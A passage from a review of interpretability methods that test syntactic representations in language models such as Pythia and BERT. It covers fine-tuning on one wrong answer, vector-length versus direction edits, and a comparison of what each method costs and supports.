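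Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked less well in longer ones such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The effect was clear up to "nurse", dropped at "said", and recovered by "liked". The sentence looks like a one-clause sentence up to "nurse", so Boguraev and colleagues concluded that transfer across clauses was weak.

### Training a model on one wrong answer

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) test for shared representations without looking for a direction in the hidden states. They train the model very briefly to give one wrong answer and measure which other answers change. If two sentences depend on the same representation, an error taught on one should spread to the other. The perturbation in the title is this change to the model's weights, not a change to its input.

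For example, they could train Pythia to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop, then test whether "Who the man liked" has become more likely to continue with "it" instead of "was". The measure of transfer is

$$R = \log\frac{\tilde p(\text{wrong})/\tilde p(\text{right})}{p(\text{wrong})/p(\text{right})},$$

where $p$ is a probability before the training and $\tilde p$ the probability after it. If the odds of the wrong word rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, then $R = \log 5$, or about 1.6.

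The control is the matching sentence without a gap, "That the man liked", with the same two words as possible continuations. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, transfer to other sentences with gaps was 0.90 higher than transfer to these controls, so the training multiplied the odds by a factor about 2.5 times as large in sentences with gaps as in the controls. Transfer was 1.18 higher than to the two controls that Boguraev and colleagues had used. No such transfer occurred before Pythia's original training. The difference between sentences with and without gaps began to appear between steps 512 and 2,000 of that training's 143,000 steps.

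The words used to test transfer never appeared in the training example. This removes a weakness that Rozner and Shain identified in the earlier study, where some constructions shared possible next words. For example, relative clauses and pseudo-clefts can both continue with "was", so transfer between them might be partly due to that shared word. Rozner and Shain also note that learned directions can produce effects in models with random weights, so an untrained Pythia would be a valuable control for the transplant experiment.

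The experimenter's expectations still have some influence on their method. They chose the learning rate and number of training steps to distinguish gap sentences from the two older controls as well as possible, although they did this on separate data. Tuning two settings probably can't create the effect, and they didn't use the closer control, which has no gap, to choose them.

Unlike Boguraev and colleagues, Rozner and Shain found substantial transfer between sentences with and without an extra clause. After subtracting transfer to the no-gap controls, the average was 0.69, compared with 1.12 to 1.36 when both sentences had the extra clause or both lacked it. The two results may be compatible, because Rozner and Shain measured only the prediction at the end, where Boguraev and colleagues' transplanted directions also recovered their effect.

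### Changing a vector's length or its direction

An edit needn't target any particular feature. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) changed either a vector's length or its direction while keeping the other fixed. They matched the two changes so that each moved the vector by the same distance. To move a vector of length 20 by a distance of 5, one can shorten it to 15, lengthen it to 25, or rotate it by about 14 degrees.

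They did this to every word's vector in layers 8 to 15 of a 24-layer Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They measured agreement accuracy on 200 minimal pairs, and prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Change of size 5 | Agreement accuracy | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | – |
| Length | 69.1% | 0.70 |
| Direction | 87.9% | 3.76 |

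Rotating the vectors harmed general prediction over five times as much but hardly affected agreement. So in the swap experiments too, a larger distortion doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in what the model predicts.

Vardhan and Teja also see a gap between encoding and use. A probe could identify parts of speech with 81.6% accuracy from a hidden state's direction alone but only 29.7% from its length alone, where guessing gives 16.7%. Yet changing the length damaged agreement more than changing the direction did. This is weaker evidence than the relative clause experiment, which probed and edited the same property. A part-of-speech probe doesn't test which noun is the subject or whether it is singular, and agreement depends on both.

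Their explanation is that length encodes a word's depth in the dependency tree. The correlation between the two is only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Changing the lengths nearly removed this correlation, but that is almost inevitable, since rotation preserves length and rescaling doesn't. The loss of accuracy may also have a simpler cause. The experiment lengthened or shortened vectors at random, and if the two sentences in a minimal pair got opposite changes, their probabilities would differ for that reason alone.

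The study also tested the role of attention by intervening on it, whereas Alleman and colleagues had only measured how attention changed in BERT. Vardhan and Teja saved the output of the attention layers from an unaltered run and inserted it into the run with altered vectors. This undid 28% of the extra prediction loss from rotation and 15% of the extra loss from changes in length. So part of the damage passes through attention, but most of it must affect the predictions in other ways.

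These results may not hold for other models. In OPT, another autoregressive model, restoring attention helped more after changes in vector length than after rotation. In TinyLlama, which rescales its vectors differently, small changes in length harmed general prediction about five times as much as rotation did.

### Unnatural states and impure directions

An edited vector combines parts that may never occur together in an ordinary sentence, so a model's response to it may not show how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three popular editing methods, including the one Boguraev and colleagues used, produce vectors that differ measurably from natural ones. This can happen even when the edits change the model's behaviour exactly as intended. Large edits are riskier. When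 Ravfogel and colleagues made the relative clause components eight times as large instead of four, errors also rose somewhat in the control sentences.

Training a model on a wrong answer avoids assembling vectors by hand, because the model computes all of them itself. The training changes the model's weights, but the change seems slight. Pythia's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 23.58 to 23.60.

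A direction can also contain more than the syntax the experimenter was looking for, as the effect of "who" and "what" suggests. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) argue that learned edits can overfit their training examples, and that earlier studies, including the one on gaps, didn't test them enough on different kinds of data.

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, address part of this criticism. They learned directions for verb agreement, pronoun gender and gaps in one language and applied them in others, across 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The directions worked across languages significantly better than in the controls, and best between languages with similar syntax. For agreement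 and gaps, they also mostly worked with next words that hadn't appeared in training. A direction tied to particular English words would have failed these tests. But the researchers point out that the method identifies a feature that affects the output, not the complete mechanism that processes it.

### What each method costs and supports

| Method | What it requires | What a positive result supports |
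|---|---|---|
| Swapping words and measuring distortion | Parsed sentences and two runs of the model for each | The vectors are sensitive to syntax |
| Trained probe | Usually thousands of labelled sentences | The vectors encode a property, unless the probe learned it by itself |
| Flipping learned directions | Thousands of labelled sentences and several classifiers per layer | The model uses that property for a particular prediction |
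| Transplanting one direction | Matched pairs of sentences and a long search over layers and positions | Several constructions use the same feature |
| Training on one wrong answer | One sentence, a matched control and access to the weights | Predictions share a representation, at an unknown place in the model |
| Changing length or direction | No labels, but access to the hidden states | Predictions depend on that aspect of the vectors, whatever it encodes |

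The difference in computing time can be large. For one size of Pythia, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald needed about 12 hours of training and 250 hours of evaluation on two graphics processors. Rozner and Shain needed 15 minutes on one processor, or 30 minutes with the no-gap controls. The slower experiment also shows at which layers and words the feature has its effect.

Swapping words still has the advantage that it works on almost any parsed sentence, while the experiments on relative clauses and gaps rely on short sentences built from templates. These experiments also edit one feature at a time, such as whether a verb is inside a clause. None of them changes how several phrases nest inside one another, so they don't test whether BERT uses this nesting, which seemed to explain why distortion grows with tree distance.
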